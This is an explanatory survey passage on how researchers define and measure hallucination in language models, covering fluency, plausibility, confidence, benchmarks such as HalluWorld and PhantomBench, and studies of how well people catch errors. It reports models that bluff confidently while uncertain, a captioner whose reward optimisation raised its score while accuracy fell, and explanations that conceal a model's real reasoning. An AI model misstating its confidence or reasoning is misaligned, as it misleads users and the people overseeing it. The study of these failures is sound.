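In their retrieval example, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, which the user places on the east coast above New York. The system retrieves a document stating that Freedonia is a fictional country from the 1933 film *Duck Soup* and has no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that Freedonia has two million people. Retrieved documents take precedence, so the claims about the capital are false and the output is a hallucination.

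Liu and colleagues mark the population claim "unknown" because nobody has established the fictional country's population. This seems inconsistent, because they judge the capital by the real world, where Freedonia doesn't exist, but judge the population within the fiction. If the model had written only "Freedonia has a population of two million", they would conclude that it hadn't hallucinated, even though it had invented the number.

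### Claims marked "unknown"

The Freedonia population, like the pharmacy missing from the clinic's record, is an extrinsic error. Either one counts as a hallucination only if the evaluator treats a claim's absence from the reference as evidence that the claim is false.

That is reasonable for a complete reference. If the Python Package Index lists every package users can install from it, a package missing from the index isn't available there. An encyclopedia is incomplete, so the Alder Street clinic may have a pharmacy even if the encyclopedia doesn't mention one. A chatbot could invent details about thousands of obscure clinics, and an evaluator using the encyclopedia would have to mark most of those details "unknown".

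Liu and colleagues recommend marking a claim as unknown or ambiguous when nobody can evaluate it, and acknowledge that such claims may need separate rules. This keeps true but obscure statements from being wrongly counted as hallucinations. However, a model could then have a lower hallucination rate because its output is harder to check, so evaluators should report how many claims they left undecided. Bang and colleagues instead count unverifiable answers as hallucinations, which makes more sense for questions written from a known page than for open conversation.

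### False beliefs and confident guesses

Liu and colleagues also want to reserve "hallucination" for errors caused by a wrong internal model of the world. They distinguish these from errors caused by poor planning, and from cases where a model "may know it is uncertain" but training has encouraged it to sound sure.

The model that named Murakami might have stored a false association between him and the prize, or it might have had no clear winner and guessed. The formal test can't distinguish these cases because it uses only the output, which contains the same false claim in both.

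Liu and colleagues also accept that a model with an excellent internal picture can hallucinate by making overconfident statements from partial information. That fits the formula but not the narrower use of the word, which covers only false beliefs. The simplest fix would be to define hallucination as a false observable claim, whatever its cause. Keeping the narrower use would require evidence from inside the model.

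The same difficulty affects Liu and colleagues' reply to researchers who see hallucination mainly as a failure of calibration, in which models guess when they should abstain. Their example is an agent whose internal picture of a webpage lacks the "Submit" button. A well-calibrated agent might admit that it doesn't know how to proceed, but it would still fail the task. The example shows that calibration doesn't repair a faulty world model. But calibration can still prevent the hallucination, since an agent that makes no false claim doesn't hallucinate by their test.

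Liu and colleagues argue that retrieval does not solve hallucination, because it only changes the information available to the model. A model may still misread a document, or be given a question that no document answers, such as whether birds could fly if gravity doubled. They also defend the practical use of a shared definition against the objection that different tasks need different engineering. They argue that their definition explains why retrieval helps with factual questions but barely helps an agent navigate a changing environment. This explanation is plausible, though an engineer could reach it without the formalism. The definition's clearest practical benefit is that it requires evaluators to state their assumptions.

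### The HalluWorld benchmark

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests the definition in worlds that a computer can fully specify. It uses small maps with doors, fires and floods; chess positions; and records of an agent working at a command line. Most answers follow from the state of the program, so people don't have to label them. For the command-line tasks, GPT-5.4 wrote the questions and rated whether each had a clear answer, which leaves more room for faulty questions.

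On the maps, GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning gave wrong answers to 0.4% of questions about what it could directly observe, but to 25.3% of questions about causes and consequences, such as where a flood would spread. What a model sees can also be changed while the world stays fixed. Giving a model more correct information doesn't always help. On one level, Claude Opus 4.6 had an error rate of 42.0% with an accurate notice board and 28.4% without it.

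Some questions require the answer "cannot determine". GPT-5.5 failed 0.1% of these uncertainty questions on the maps, but 23.1% in the command-line tasks. The scoring of these questions goes beyond the unified definition. If a model guesses that a room it has never seen inside contains a key, the guess may be true in the reference world, but Liu and colleagues would still count it as a hallucination. To make this fit the definition, they would have to read the guess as also claiming that the available evidence is enough to establish the answer.

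The benchmark also counts failed calculations as hallucinations. A model that works out the wrong chess position after two moves has made a false claim about the reference world, even if it read the original board correctly. When every question has a fixed answer, almost any mistake is a false claim, so the unified definition comes close to that of Xu and colleagues.

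## Fluency and nonsense

A reader can often judge fluency and nonsense from the output alone, whereas a checker needs a reference to find a false or unfaithful claim. Definitions of hallucination that use these two attributes appear to conflict. SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6 covered only "fluent overgeneration", but the definition by Ji and colleagues includes "nonsensical" text, which one would expect to read badly. Whether the definitions conflict depends on the meanings of "fluent" and "nonsensical", which researchers have used loosely.

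### What evaluators mean by fluency

Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, examined 165 papers that reported a human evaluation and were published between 2000 and 2019 at the main specialist conferences on text generation. The papers contained 478 evaluations, each of a single quality. They used 204 different names for these qualities, which Howcroft and colleagues reduced to 71 distinct criteria by working out what each evaluation had actually measured. This was often difficult, because 279 of the evaluations were reported without a definition and 311 without the question put to evaluators.

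"Fluency" was the least consistent name. It had 15 meanings by the published count, although the list gives one of them twice. Some authors meant grammaticality, some readability and some how human the text seemed, and many combined several of these. An evaluator might be asked, for example, "how grammatical and readable is this text?", which has no obvious answer for a sentence that is grammatical but hard to follow.

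The exact count depends on judgment. In trials of their scheme, Howcroft and colleagues agreed only slightly more often than chance about which criterion an evaluation measured (Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.12 to 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They attribute this partly to the missing definitions. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a standard form for reporting human evaluations, takes some of its questions from their work.

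Howcroft and colleagues also wrote their own definitions, which help to separate fluency from its neighbours. The examples here are invented:

| Quality | What it measures | A sentence that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | Freedom from grammatical errors | "The clinic have four doctor." |
| Fluency, in a narrow sense | How well the text flows, as opposed to a string of unconnected parts | "Clinic. Doctors, four. Opening, 2015." |
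| Naturalness | How likely a native speaker would be to use it in that situation | "The clinic is in possession of doctors to the number of four." |
| Readability | How easily one can read it without going back | "The clinic the council the town elected funded has four doctors." |
| Coherence | Whether the content is logical, well structured and meaningful | "The clinic has four doctors because it opened in 2015." |

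In definitions of hallucination, "fluency" usually means both grammaticality and naturalness. Coherence is the most important quality to keep separate from fluency, since a sentence can be well formed and still make no sense.

Adequacy, a term from translation, is how much of the source's meaning the output preserves. Ji and colleagues report that translation researchers use it interchangeably with faithfulness, but adequacy also depends on leaving nothing out. "The clinic has four doctors" is faithful to the Alder Street record but would be an inadequate translation because it omits the opening year.

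### Ratings and perplexity

Researchers usually measure fluency by asking people to judge it. In the sample collected by Howcroft and colleagues, evaluators most often scored outputs one at a time, and less often ranked several against each other. However, people may not separate fluency from content when they judge. Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, note that fluency and adequacy ratings correlate highly, and suggest that awkward wording may lower adequacy scores.

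The common automatic measure is perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text easy to predict. The model gives each word a probability based on the words before it. For a text of N words w₁, …, w_N,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σₖ log p(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁) ),

where the sum runs over all N words. Suppose a model gives the five words of "The clinic opened in 2012" the probabilities 0.2, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.02. Their product is 0.00001, so the perplexity is (1/0.00001)^(1/5) = 10. On average, the model found each word as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely words. If it gave every word of "Opened the 2012 in clinic" a probability of 0.001, the perplexity of the scrambled version would be 1,000.

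The measure separates those two sentences well, but it doesn't distinguish a right year from a wrong one. If the model also gives "2015", the year in the record, a probability of 0.02, the faithful sentence also has a perplexity of 10. If "2015" is a little rarer in the training text and gets 0.01, the faithful sentence has a worse score, about 11.5. The model estimates which words tend to follow which, and its training text may not mention Alder Street.

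Low perplexity doesn't guarantee fluency. Ji and colleagues describe early findings that maximizing likelihood in training and generation can lead to "degeneration", meaning text that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop. Once a phrase has appeared several times, a language model can easily predict that it will appear again.

Martindale and colleagues compared several such measures with human fluency ratings of translations into English from six languages. The average log probability per word, which is the logarithm of perplexity with the sign reversed, correlated with the ratings at only 0.27. Their best variant reached 0.36. It adjusts each word's score for how common the word is and averages the middle half of the scores, so that one odd word doesn't dominate. These figures come from a simple language model that predicts each word from only the four before it, and a modern one would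 probably do better.

### Fluent mistranslations

Machine translation shows why researchers began to mention fluency when describing errors. Until the mid-2010s, most systems were statistical and assembled translations from phrases found in translated texts. Neural systems then replaced them. These generate a translation word by word from a representation of the whole sentence, and their output was much more fluent.

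*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compared neural and statistical machine translation by training German-to-English systems on text from one field at a time and testing them on text from the others. One test sentence, from film subtitles, was "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you").

| Training text | Neural system | Statistical system |
|---|---|---|
| Law | "Sughum gravecorn." | "In order to implement dich Schaue." |
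| Medicine | "EMEA / MB / 049 / 01-EN-Final Work progamme for 2002" | "Schaue by dich around." |
| Computing | "Switches to paused." | "To Schaue by itself." |
| Koran | "Take heed of your own souls." | "And you see." |
| Subtitles | "Look around you." | "Look around you." |

Most of the bad statistical translations leave German words in the output, so readers can tell that something has gone wrong. The neural translation "Take heed of your own souls" has no such sign of error. Koehn and Knowles were concerned that this kind of "hallucinated content" would mislead people who use machine translation to get the gist of a foreign text. The pattern has exceptions, since the statistical system also produced a fluent mistranslation, "And you see", and the neural system produced "Sughum gravecorn", which isn't English.

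Too little training data had a similar effect. A neural system trained on about 377,000 English words and their Spanish translations translated "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" as a Spanish phrase about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination.

Martindale and colleagues tried to count these errors. They called a translation h "fluently inadequate" if, for a human reference translation r,

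fluency(h) > τ_f and adequacy(h, r) < τ_a,

where τ_f and τ_a are thresholds. They set the fluency threshold so that 90% of human translations would pass, and the adequacy threshold so that 99% of deliberately mismatched sentence pairs would fail. They then tested 36 systems on transcripts of TED talks. In one case, a neural system translated a Chinese sentence about crows teaching their young as "i 'm afraid i 'm not going to have to go to bed."

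All systems made such errors in fewer than 2% of segments, but neural systems made them more often than statistical ones. This result probably depends mostly on the adequacy half of the test. In an earlier check against human ratings, only 61% of the translations that the measure labelled fluent were also rated fluent by people. People rated 57% of all the translations fluent, so labelling every translation fluent would have been almost as precise.

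*Machine Translation Believability* (Martindale, Duh and Carpuat, 2021) points out that a bad translation can convince people who can't read the source because its apparent meaning seems likely, as well as because it is fluent.

### Detached and repetitive translations

Agarwal and colleagues found the translations they called hallucinations by making small changes to the input. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) used a version of this test in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*. They added one common word to the start of a sentence that the system had translated reasonably well. If the new translation had almost nothing in common with the old one, they counted it as a hallucination. They found hallucinations for 51 of the 100 training sentences that the system had memorized most strongly, but for only 1 of 100 others. The test does not measure whether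 the new translation is fluent.

Raunak and colleagues used the term "natural hallucination" for a severely inadequate translation of an unaltered sentence, "fluent or otherwise". They divided these into two types. A detached hallucination is fluent but has nothing to do with the source. For example, one translation of a German sentence about rigorous inspections began "blood alone moves the wheel of history". An oscillatory hallucination is an inadequate translation that repeats itself. For a sentence about producing 30 million pizzas, one system wrote about the US and used the phrase "has been in" three times.

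The same paper introduces hallucinations as fully or moderately fluent, which suits the detached type better. The types can have related causes, which is one reason to keep them together. Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs to about 160,000 good ones and retrained their system. When the bad data paired a few English sentences with many unrelated German ones, the system translated a remark about an unpleasant situation as a fluent sentence about a football player's victory. When it paired a few German sentences with many unrelated English ones, the same remark became a rambling sentence with "has been in the past" in it twice. These are single examples, but a definition that required fluency would separate these two errors despite their similar causes.

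Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, looked for hallucinations in ordinary German-to-English translation. They had professional translators label 3,415 translations, chosen mostly because automatic detectors had found them suspicious. The translators identified 294 hallucinations of three types:

| Type | What the source is about | Translation | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
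| Fully detached | Going up to the rooms and enjoying the view | "The staff were very friendly and helpful." | 118 |
| Strongly detached | The high price, above all in Stockholm, of bus and subway tickets | "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station." | 90 |
| Oscillatory | The meaning of the term "aporia" | "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." | 86 |

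The fully detached translations included only 44 different sentences. Four were exact copies of sentences in the training data, and the others contained long stretches that occur there often. People had written much of the wording, which helps to explain why the translations were fluent.

If repetition makes a text disfluent, requiring hallucinations to be fluent would exclude the 86 oscillatory cases, 29% of the total. But the sentence about aporia is grammatical, even though it isn't natural English and fails the separate criterion that Howcroft and colleagues call nonredundancy. A rater's decision would therefore depend on which meaning of "fluency" the instructions implied. Outside translation, the same repetition might be called "degeneration" instead of "hallucination".

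These definitions allow for varying degrees of fluency but exclude several kinds of error. Guerreiro and colleagues exclude translations that leave something out, as well as wrong names and dates, which they regard as failed attempts to translate the source. A translation that changed the clinic's opening year from 2015 to 2012 would therefore contain an error but not a hallucination. Raunak and colleagues likewise exclude translations that are too short or that copy the source, both of which Agarwal and colleagues had counted as hallucinations. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) keeps the division between "largely fluent" detached hallucinations and oscillatory ones.

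Automatic detectors also catch some types of hallucination better than others. COMET-QE, a program that rates translations without a human reference, missed almost all the fully detached hallucinations but did well on the oscillatory ones. This would be expected if its ratings depended partly on how well a text reads. Guerreiro and colleagues offer another explanation, that such programs are trained on too few terrible translations.

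The best detector that needed no reference translation was the average log probability of the words, which is also used to calculate perplexity. The translation system computed these probabilities from both the German sentence and the preceding English words. "The staff were very friendly and helpful" is easy to predict as English but hard to predict as a translation of a sentence about opening windows. Perplexity is therefore only a rough measure of fluency when computed without the source, but including the source can help detect a fluent sentence that doesn't belong there.

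### Three kinds of nonsense

The translations also show that "nonsensical" has at least three meanings. Koehn and Knowles called most of the neural output for "Look around you" nonsensical, but "Sughum gravecorn" and "Take heed of your own souls" are nonsense for different reasons.

"Sughum gravecorn" and "Clinic of the four the opened" are broken language. Nobody can work out what they are supposed to mean, and they aren't fluent in any ordinary sense.

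"The clinic opened four doctors in the pharmacy of 2015" is grammatical but has no coherent meaning. Whether it is fluent depends on the rater's instructions. It passes a test of grammar, but a rater asked whether a native speaker would ever write it should reject it. Self-contradictions are a borderline case. Van Deemter's "veggie steak restaurant" can't exist if the words are read strictly, but a reader may well imagine a restaurant that serves steaks made of vegetables.

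A sentence can be meaningful and completely fluent but absurd in its context. "Take heed of your own souls" would be unremarkable in a religious text, but it is nonsense as a translation of "Look around you". Van Deemter's example, "The cat is on the mat", is likewise nonsense as the description of a restaurant. Readers need the source or the conversation to notice anything wrong with such sentences.

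Given these differences, most of what Ji and colleagues write can be reconciled. They describe hallucinated text as seeming "fluent and natural despite being unfaithful and nonsensical". This fits text that is absurd in its context, and grammatical nonsense if fluency means little more than grammar, but it can't fit broken language, which their definition also covers. One of their examples of translation errors, the repetitive sentence about the US, hardly seems natural. The description is best read as describing typical hallucinations, not as a condition that every hallucination must meet.

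If a definition required fluency, the word "nonsensical" would add little to it. The fluency condition would exclude broken language, and where there is a source, text that is absurd in its context is normally already unfaithful. The word would still be needed to cover grammatical nonsense, which may make no claim that anyone could check, and irrelevant replies in a conversation without a source.

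### Fluency in current models

Van Deemter argues that fluency and clarity "can only amplify the risks" of an untrue text, because people are more likely to take a well-written falsehood seriously. The argument is convincing, but he doesn't measure the effect. Martindale and colleagues also leave open how often fluent mistranslations mislead users.

Kim and colleagues use the confidence of the wording, rather than fluency, to define hallucination. They agree that an error is more dangerous when nothing prompts the reader to check it, but they argue that current models are "fluent by default", so fluency "draws no useful boundary" between outputs.

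The two positions are compatible. Fluency can make every falsehood more dangerous and still be useless for distinguishing one falsehood from another. If Kim and colleagues are right, every output would meet a fluency requirement, so the old disagreement about whether to include one no longer affects results. In the data from Guerreiro and colleagues, however, a fluency requirement could exclude more than a quarter of the hallucinations.

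Kim and colleagues assert that models are fluent by default, but they don't measure fluency. The claim is probably right about leading models writing everyday English. It is less certain for languages with little training text, since a shortage of suitable data caused the older translation systems to go wrong. The Persian idioms that Hosseini and colleagues collected in 2026 suggest a subtler failure. An invented idiom such as "a mouse in a haystack" can be grammatical but unnatural, because a native speaker wouldn't use it. A rater who checked only the grammar would call it fluent, and so might a reader still learning Persian.

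## Plausibility

Whether an output is plausible depends on who reads it, but many definitions of hallucination require plausibility without specifying a reader. Merriam-Webster, quoted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), defines a hallucination as "a plausible but false or misleading response" from an AI algorithm. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) calls it a "plausible falsehood".

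### Four senses of "plausible"

Researchers use the word in at least four senses:

- An output is probable if the available evidence makes it likely to be true.
- It is believable if a particular reader would accept it.
- It resembles a correct answer if it has the right form, such as a date in reply to a question about a date.
- It is likely under a model if a language model gives it a high probability.

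An answer can seem plausible without being probable, as an example from Kalai and colleagues shows. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Each answer has the form of a correct one, and a stranger would have no reason to reject it. But without further evidence, any date has only about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so none of the three was probable. The model changed its answer each time, which suggests that it didn't give any date a very high probability either.

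"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the answers of three chatbots that were asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", DeepSeek gave another title and a Harvard degree, and Llama gave a third title and a degree from MIT. Kalai wrote "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" at Carnegie Mellon. A layman could believe any of the invented citations, while a colleague who knew where Kalai had studied would reject the Harvard and MIT ones. A model may also give each invented title a low probability because so many other titles would fit equally well.

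Kalai and colleagues use plausibility to limit what they call a hallucination, but their theory doesn't depend on any of these senses of the word. They divide a set of plausible strings into valid strings V and errors E, and define a model's error rate as p̂(E), the probability that its output falls in E. They don't give a test for deciding which strings are plausible. Their main theorem sets a lower limit on the error rate, based on how hard it is to tell valid strings from errors. They point out that the theorem still holds if one adds a set of nonsensical strings N and counts those as errors too, so that the error rate becomes p̂(N ∪ E).

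"Why Language Models Hallucinate" defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, but one of its examples is barely plausible. When several models were asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", some answers were as high as 7. A number is the right form of answer, but nobody who looked at the word would believe that seven of its eight letters are Ds.

In the annotation guide for *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a claim in an image description is not a hallucination if it is a "plausible visual inference". Annotators should accept "This is a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in the background, but mark "This is a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination if the picture shows a generic tropical beach. Here "plausible" means probable given the picture. The claim about Thailand is only believable, but that would make it plausible under a definition such as Merriam-Webster's.

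### Who has to be convinced

Of the senses of "plausible", believability best explains why plausible errors are dangerous, but it depends on what the reader knows. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined feedback that a language model wrote on statistics exams. The researchers expected students to notice some errors quickly, such as failing to recognize that €0.30 equals 30 cents. They were more worried about wrong explanations that were convincingly worded. For example, some feedback on choosing a correlation coefficient didn't mention that Spearman's is valid for ordinal data, meaning data that can be ranked. A student still learning statistics might not notice that omission, though a statistician would.

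Physicians in a hospital study responded differently to the same invented claim. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 draft notes that found one invented claim, that staff had applied a splint and a dressing. Six physicians each edited the draft containing it. Five removed the claim, and the least experienced left it in, though that physician may have overlooked it rather than believed it.

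If a definition requires the reader to believe the false claim, the splint was a hallucination for at most one of the six physicians and only an error for the rest. The system's hallucination rate would then fall if the hospital hired more experienced doctors, even if the drafts stayed the same. A panel of experts would also find fewer hallucinations than a panel of laymen in the same outputs, because the experts would believe fewer of the errors.

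A strict reader-based definition also makes it impossible for a reader to recognize a hallucination at first sight. In the survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants had personally experienced hallucinations, and one of them explained, "They contradicted common sense". Under this definition, that person had noticed only ordinary errors. Another participant had noticed none but couldn't "rule out being affected", an answer that fits both someone who has never encountered a hallucination and someone who has believed every one.

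A definition could avoid this by specifying a typical reader, as Rashkin et al. do when they use a "generic hearer" to judge whether a source supports a sentence. It could also require only that the output look like an answer, but most wrong answers from current models do, so the condition would exclude very little. Liu et al. and Kim et al. define hallucination without a plausibility condition.

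*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* treats hallucination as a property of the output and uses a ten-item questionnaire to measure "perceived reliability", the reader's judgment of that output. In one study, 193 people tried prompts meant to elicit hallucinations and then completed the questionnaire. On a scale from −1 to 1, their average rating was 0.34 for factual accuracy but only 0.09 for presentation that didn't deceive. The researchers didn't check whether the answers were true, so the ratings don't show how many errors people missed. Separating hallucination from the reader's judgment is still the better approach, because the number of hallucinations then doesn't depend on who reads the text, though the number of people deceived does.

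### PhantomBench

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested whether models invent information about things that don't exist, and whether plausible names make this more likely. They created 62,411 names. For technical terms, they blended parts of real words and put the result into a real term, so that "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". For events and other named things, they attached a distinctive word to a common pattern to produce names such as "Battle for Wagner". They discarded any name that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents.

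They then asked models whether each thing existed, what it was, and when and where it arose. Another language model judged which responses abstained, and all other responses counted as hallucinations. The six models tested on every name hallucinated on 16.2% of questions about existence and 33.4% of questions about meaning. Their overall rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, Gemma 3 answered North Tarrytown, New York.

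To find out which names drew the most invention, Jung and Gonen calculated a hallucination rate for each name from 28 responses (seven models and four types of question). They compared these rates with features of the names using Spearman's ρ, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1:

| Feature of the name | ρ with hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Probability under a language model | 0.19 |
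| Most surprising transition between words | −0.20 |
| Similarity to the real name it came from | 0.21 |
| Similarity of its words to one another, by two measures | 0.11 and −0.03 |

Models invented more answers for more plausible names, and the first three correlations had the same sign in all seven models. But the relationship is weak, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the rankings. Part of the third correlation may also arise because models sometimes answered about a real thing with a similar name. For instance, a model asked about "deathinducing excitation" might describe the real "death-inducing signaling complex".

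These features measure a name's form and its probability under a model, not whether people find it believable. Jung and Gonen asked two fluent English speakers to rate how well formed a sample of names seemed. For technical terms, their agreement was barely above chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.056). They rated invented terms 3.89 out of 5 on average and rare real terms 3.50, a difference that could be due to chance.

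The correlations also concern the plausibility of the question's subject, not of the answer. A model could give an absurd account of a conference with a plausible name, or a believable account of "entermolecule chemistry". PhantomBench is therefore evidence that models hallucinate somewhat more when asked about plausible subjects, but it doesn't measure how plausible the hallucinations are.

### Resemblance to correct answers

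Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, examined captions from image-captioning systems that had gone through a second stage of training. This stage rewarded captions for a high CIDEr score, which measures how similar a caption is to those people wrote for the same image. On images of unfamiliar kinds of objects, the extra training raised the VinVL Base model's score from 83.1 to 87.5, but it also raised the share of captions that mentioned an object missing from the image, from 21.2% to 32.1%. In its caption for an image of a green garbage can with a face on it, the retrained model replaced the face with "a picture of a dog".

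The effect was much smaller on familiar images, where the share rose from 10.0% to 10.9%. For a larger model, OFA Large, the share fell slightly on these images. Dai and colleagues speculated that the reward favoured captions worded like human ones, and that such captions "can be plausible but not faithful". They didn't ask readers whether they believed the captions, so "plausible" here means similar to a typical correct caption. The systems are old, but the study is still a clear example of a model becoming less accurate while its score for resemblance to human captions improved.

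*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) compared two sets of false answers to 212 questions, one made up by people and the other by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was asked for plausible false answers. The model's answers were closer to correct responses, with similarity scores of 0.86 to 0.96, compared with 0.72 to 0.92 for the human ones. This didn't make them harder to catch, at least for the automatic detectors tested, which caught 69% to 78% of the human answers and 73% to 76% of the model's.

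Some benchmarks use errors that are designed to be plausible. *C-FAITH* (2025), a Chinese benchmark, instructs a language model to "skillfully integrate partial truths to increase plausibility" when writing wrong answers. Such a benchmark can test whether a detector catches plausible errors, but it can't measure how often models produce them in ordinary use.

### How well people spot plausible errors

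Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine and suggests that beginners are poor at spotting errors. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations significantly reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. After misleading explanations, the students were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Because the trial was randomized, it is better evidence of harm than a survey of what people think they noticed.

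In *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025) had final-year students assess language models' answers to clinical cases. The students identified AI errors with only 56% accuracy, according to *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model*. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) gives a similar figure for medical trainees, 55% overall and 44.2% in complex cases. These percentages depend on the share of correct answers in the test as well as on skill. If 60% of the answers were correct, a student who accepted every answer would score 60%.

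A general warning may not help much. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) ran a randomized trial with medical students and concluded, as their title states, that *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*.

Experience seems to help people spot hallucinations. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of a medical model's responses, and cardiologists supervising the model usually caught its hallucinations. However, the 6.5% figure leaves out any errors convincing enough to fool the cardiologists who reported it.

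Whether a hallucination fools a reader depends on checking as well as expertise. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* notes that students can easily look up whether a cited reference exists, while noticing flawed reasoning requires knowledge of the subject. A layman who at first believes an invented dissertation title could therefore expose it with a library search. Experts can fail to check. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* describes lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting invented court cases that they believed were real.

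Readers can be too suspicious as well as too trusting, and a test that uses only false answers would miss cases where they find true text implausible. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of disinformation, participants correctly identified 75.1% of the fake AI-written items but only 65.8% of the true ones. The fakes were deliberate, so these figures may not apply to hallucinations.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant link between actual and perceived hallucinations in explanations of an automated agent's behaviour, and concludes that participants couldn't detect them. That conclusion is too strong for the data. The odds of perceiving a hallucination were 1.62 times as high when one was present, but the published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.26 to 10, which is compatible with both no ability to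 detect hallucinations and considerable ability.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Research on how models explain their outputs uses "faithful" in its other sense, for an explanation that reflects how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A convincing explanation that misrepresents the model's reasoning may be the worst outcome, because the judge would rely on it.

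Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because they would already need to know the model's reasoning. Showing that explanations improve people's decisions doesn't establish faithfulness either. A program could highlight random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

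Researchers can instead change the input and see how the answer changes. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) compares the factors that an explanation presents as influential with those that change the model's answers. On a task about social bias, this comparison revealed explanations that hid the influence of bias. Researchers still have no agreed test, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that existing tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

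*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) observes that the two meanings of "faithful" are easy to confuse. Suppose a chatbot reads the Alder Street record, writes "The clinic has four doctors", and explains that it took the number from the record. The statement is faithful to the source. But if an experimenter changes the record to six doctors and the chatbot still writes "four" with the same explanation, the number evidently didn't depend on the record, so the original explanation was probably unfaithful to the model's reasoning. "Plausible but unfaithful" can therefore describe a believable caption that is wrong about an image, or a believable account of reasoning that never took place.

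Plausibility and faithfulness can still occur together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between them, though the sample was small and GPT-4o, rather than people, judged plausibility. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can*, define plausibility as how persuasive an explanation seems to human evaluators, and count an explanation as hallucinated if it is plausible but unfaithful. However, they calculate plausibility from features such as length, markers like "first" and "second", and keywords repeated from the question. A padded but unconvincing explanation can therefore score higher than a short, convincing one.

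## Confidence

Many definitions of hallucination mention confidence because wrong answers are easier to believe when they sound sure. These definitions use the word in two senses. Expressed confidence is how sure the wording sounds to a reader. Internal confidence is the model's certainty as estimated from its probabilities, its internal states, or the agreement between its answers to a repeated question. The audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues defined confidence as the absence of qualifiers, which covers only expressed confidence, while many automatic detectors measure only internal confidence.

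### How researchers measure each kind

The usual signs of low expressed confidence are hedges such as "perhaps" and abstentions. Some evaluations search replies for set phrases, while others use a language model to read them. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can also signal uncertainty by leaving out details or asking a question. When asked for a date, a model that answers "Sometime in autumn" makes a less specific claim than one that answers "September 30", although neither reply contains a hedge.

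Researchers can also ask the model for a confidence score. Kim and colleagues' prompt requested a best guess and a score from 0% to 100%. The score is still expressed confidence, because the model writes it as part of its reply. Models gave high scores to wrong answers and scores near zero when they declined to answer, so the score added little to what the wording of the reply already conveyed.

There are several ways to estimate internal confidence:

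- Token probabilities are the probabilities a model assigns to each word, or piece of a word, as it writes. A wide gap between the likeliest token and the next also suggests confidence.
- Agreement across samples is how often the model gives the same answer when someone runs the same question several times.
- P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "true" when someone shows it an answer and asks whether the answer is right.
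- Internal states are the numbers inside the network. Researchers train a small classifier to predict from them whether an answer is correct.

The two kinds of confidence can come apart. Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the Alder Street clinic opened, without giving it the clinic's record. The correct year is 2012, and the chatbot answers 2015. There are four cases:

| | Repeated runs all give 2015 | Repeated runs give several years |
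|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 2015." | Sounds sure and is sure | Sounds sure but is unsure |
| "Perhaps it opened in 2015." | Sounds unsure but is sure | Sounds unsure and is unsure |

A model bluffs when it asserts something flatly while unsure. DeepSeek-V3 bluffed when it gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai without hedging any of them. Someone who asked only once could not have known that the model was unsure. The opposite mismatch is hedging while sure, which a chatbot that adds "perhaps" to everything could do.

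### Semantic entropy

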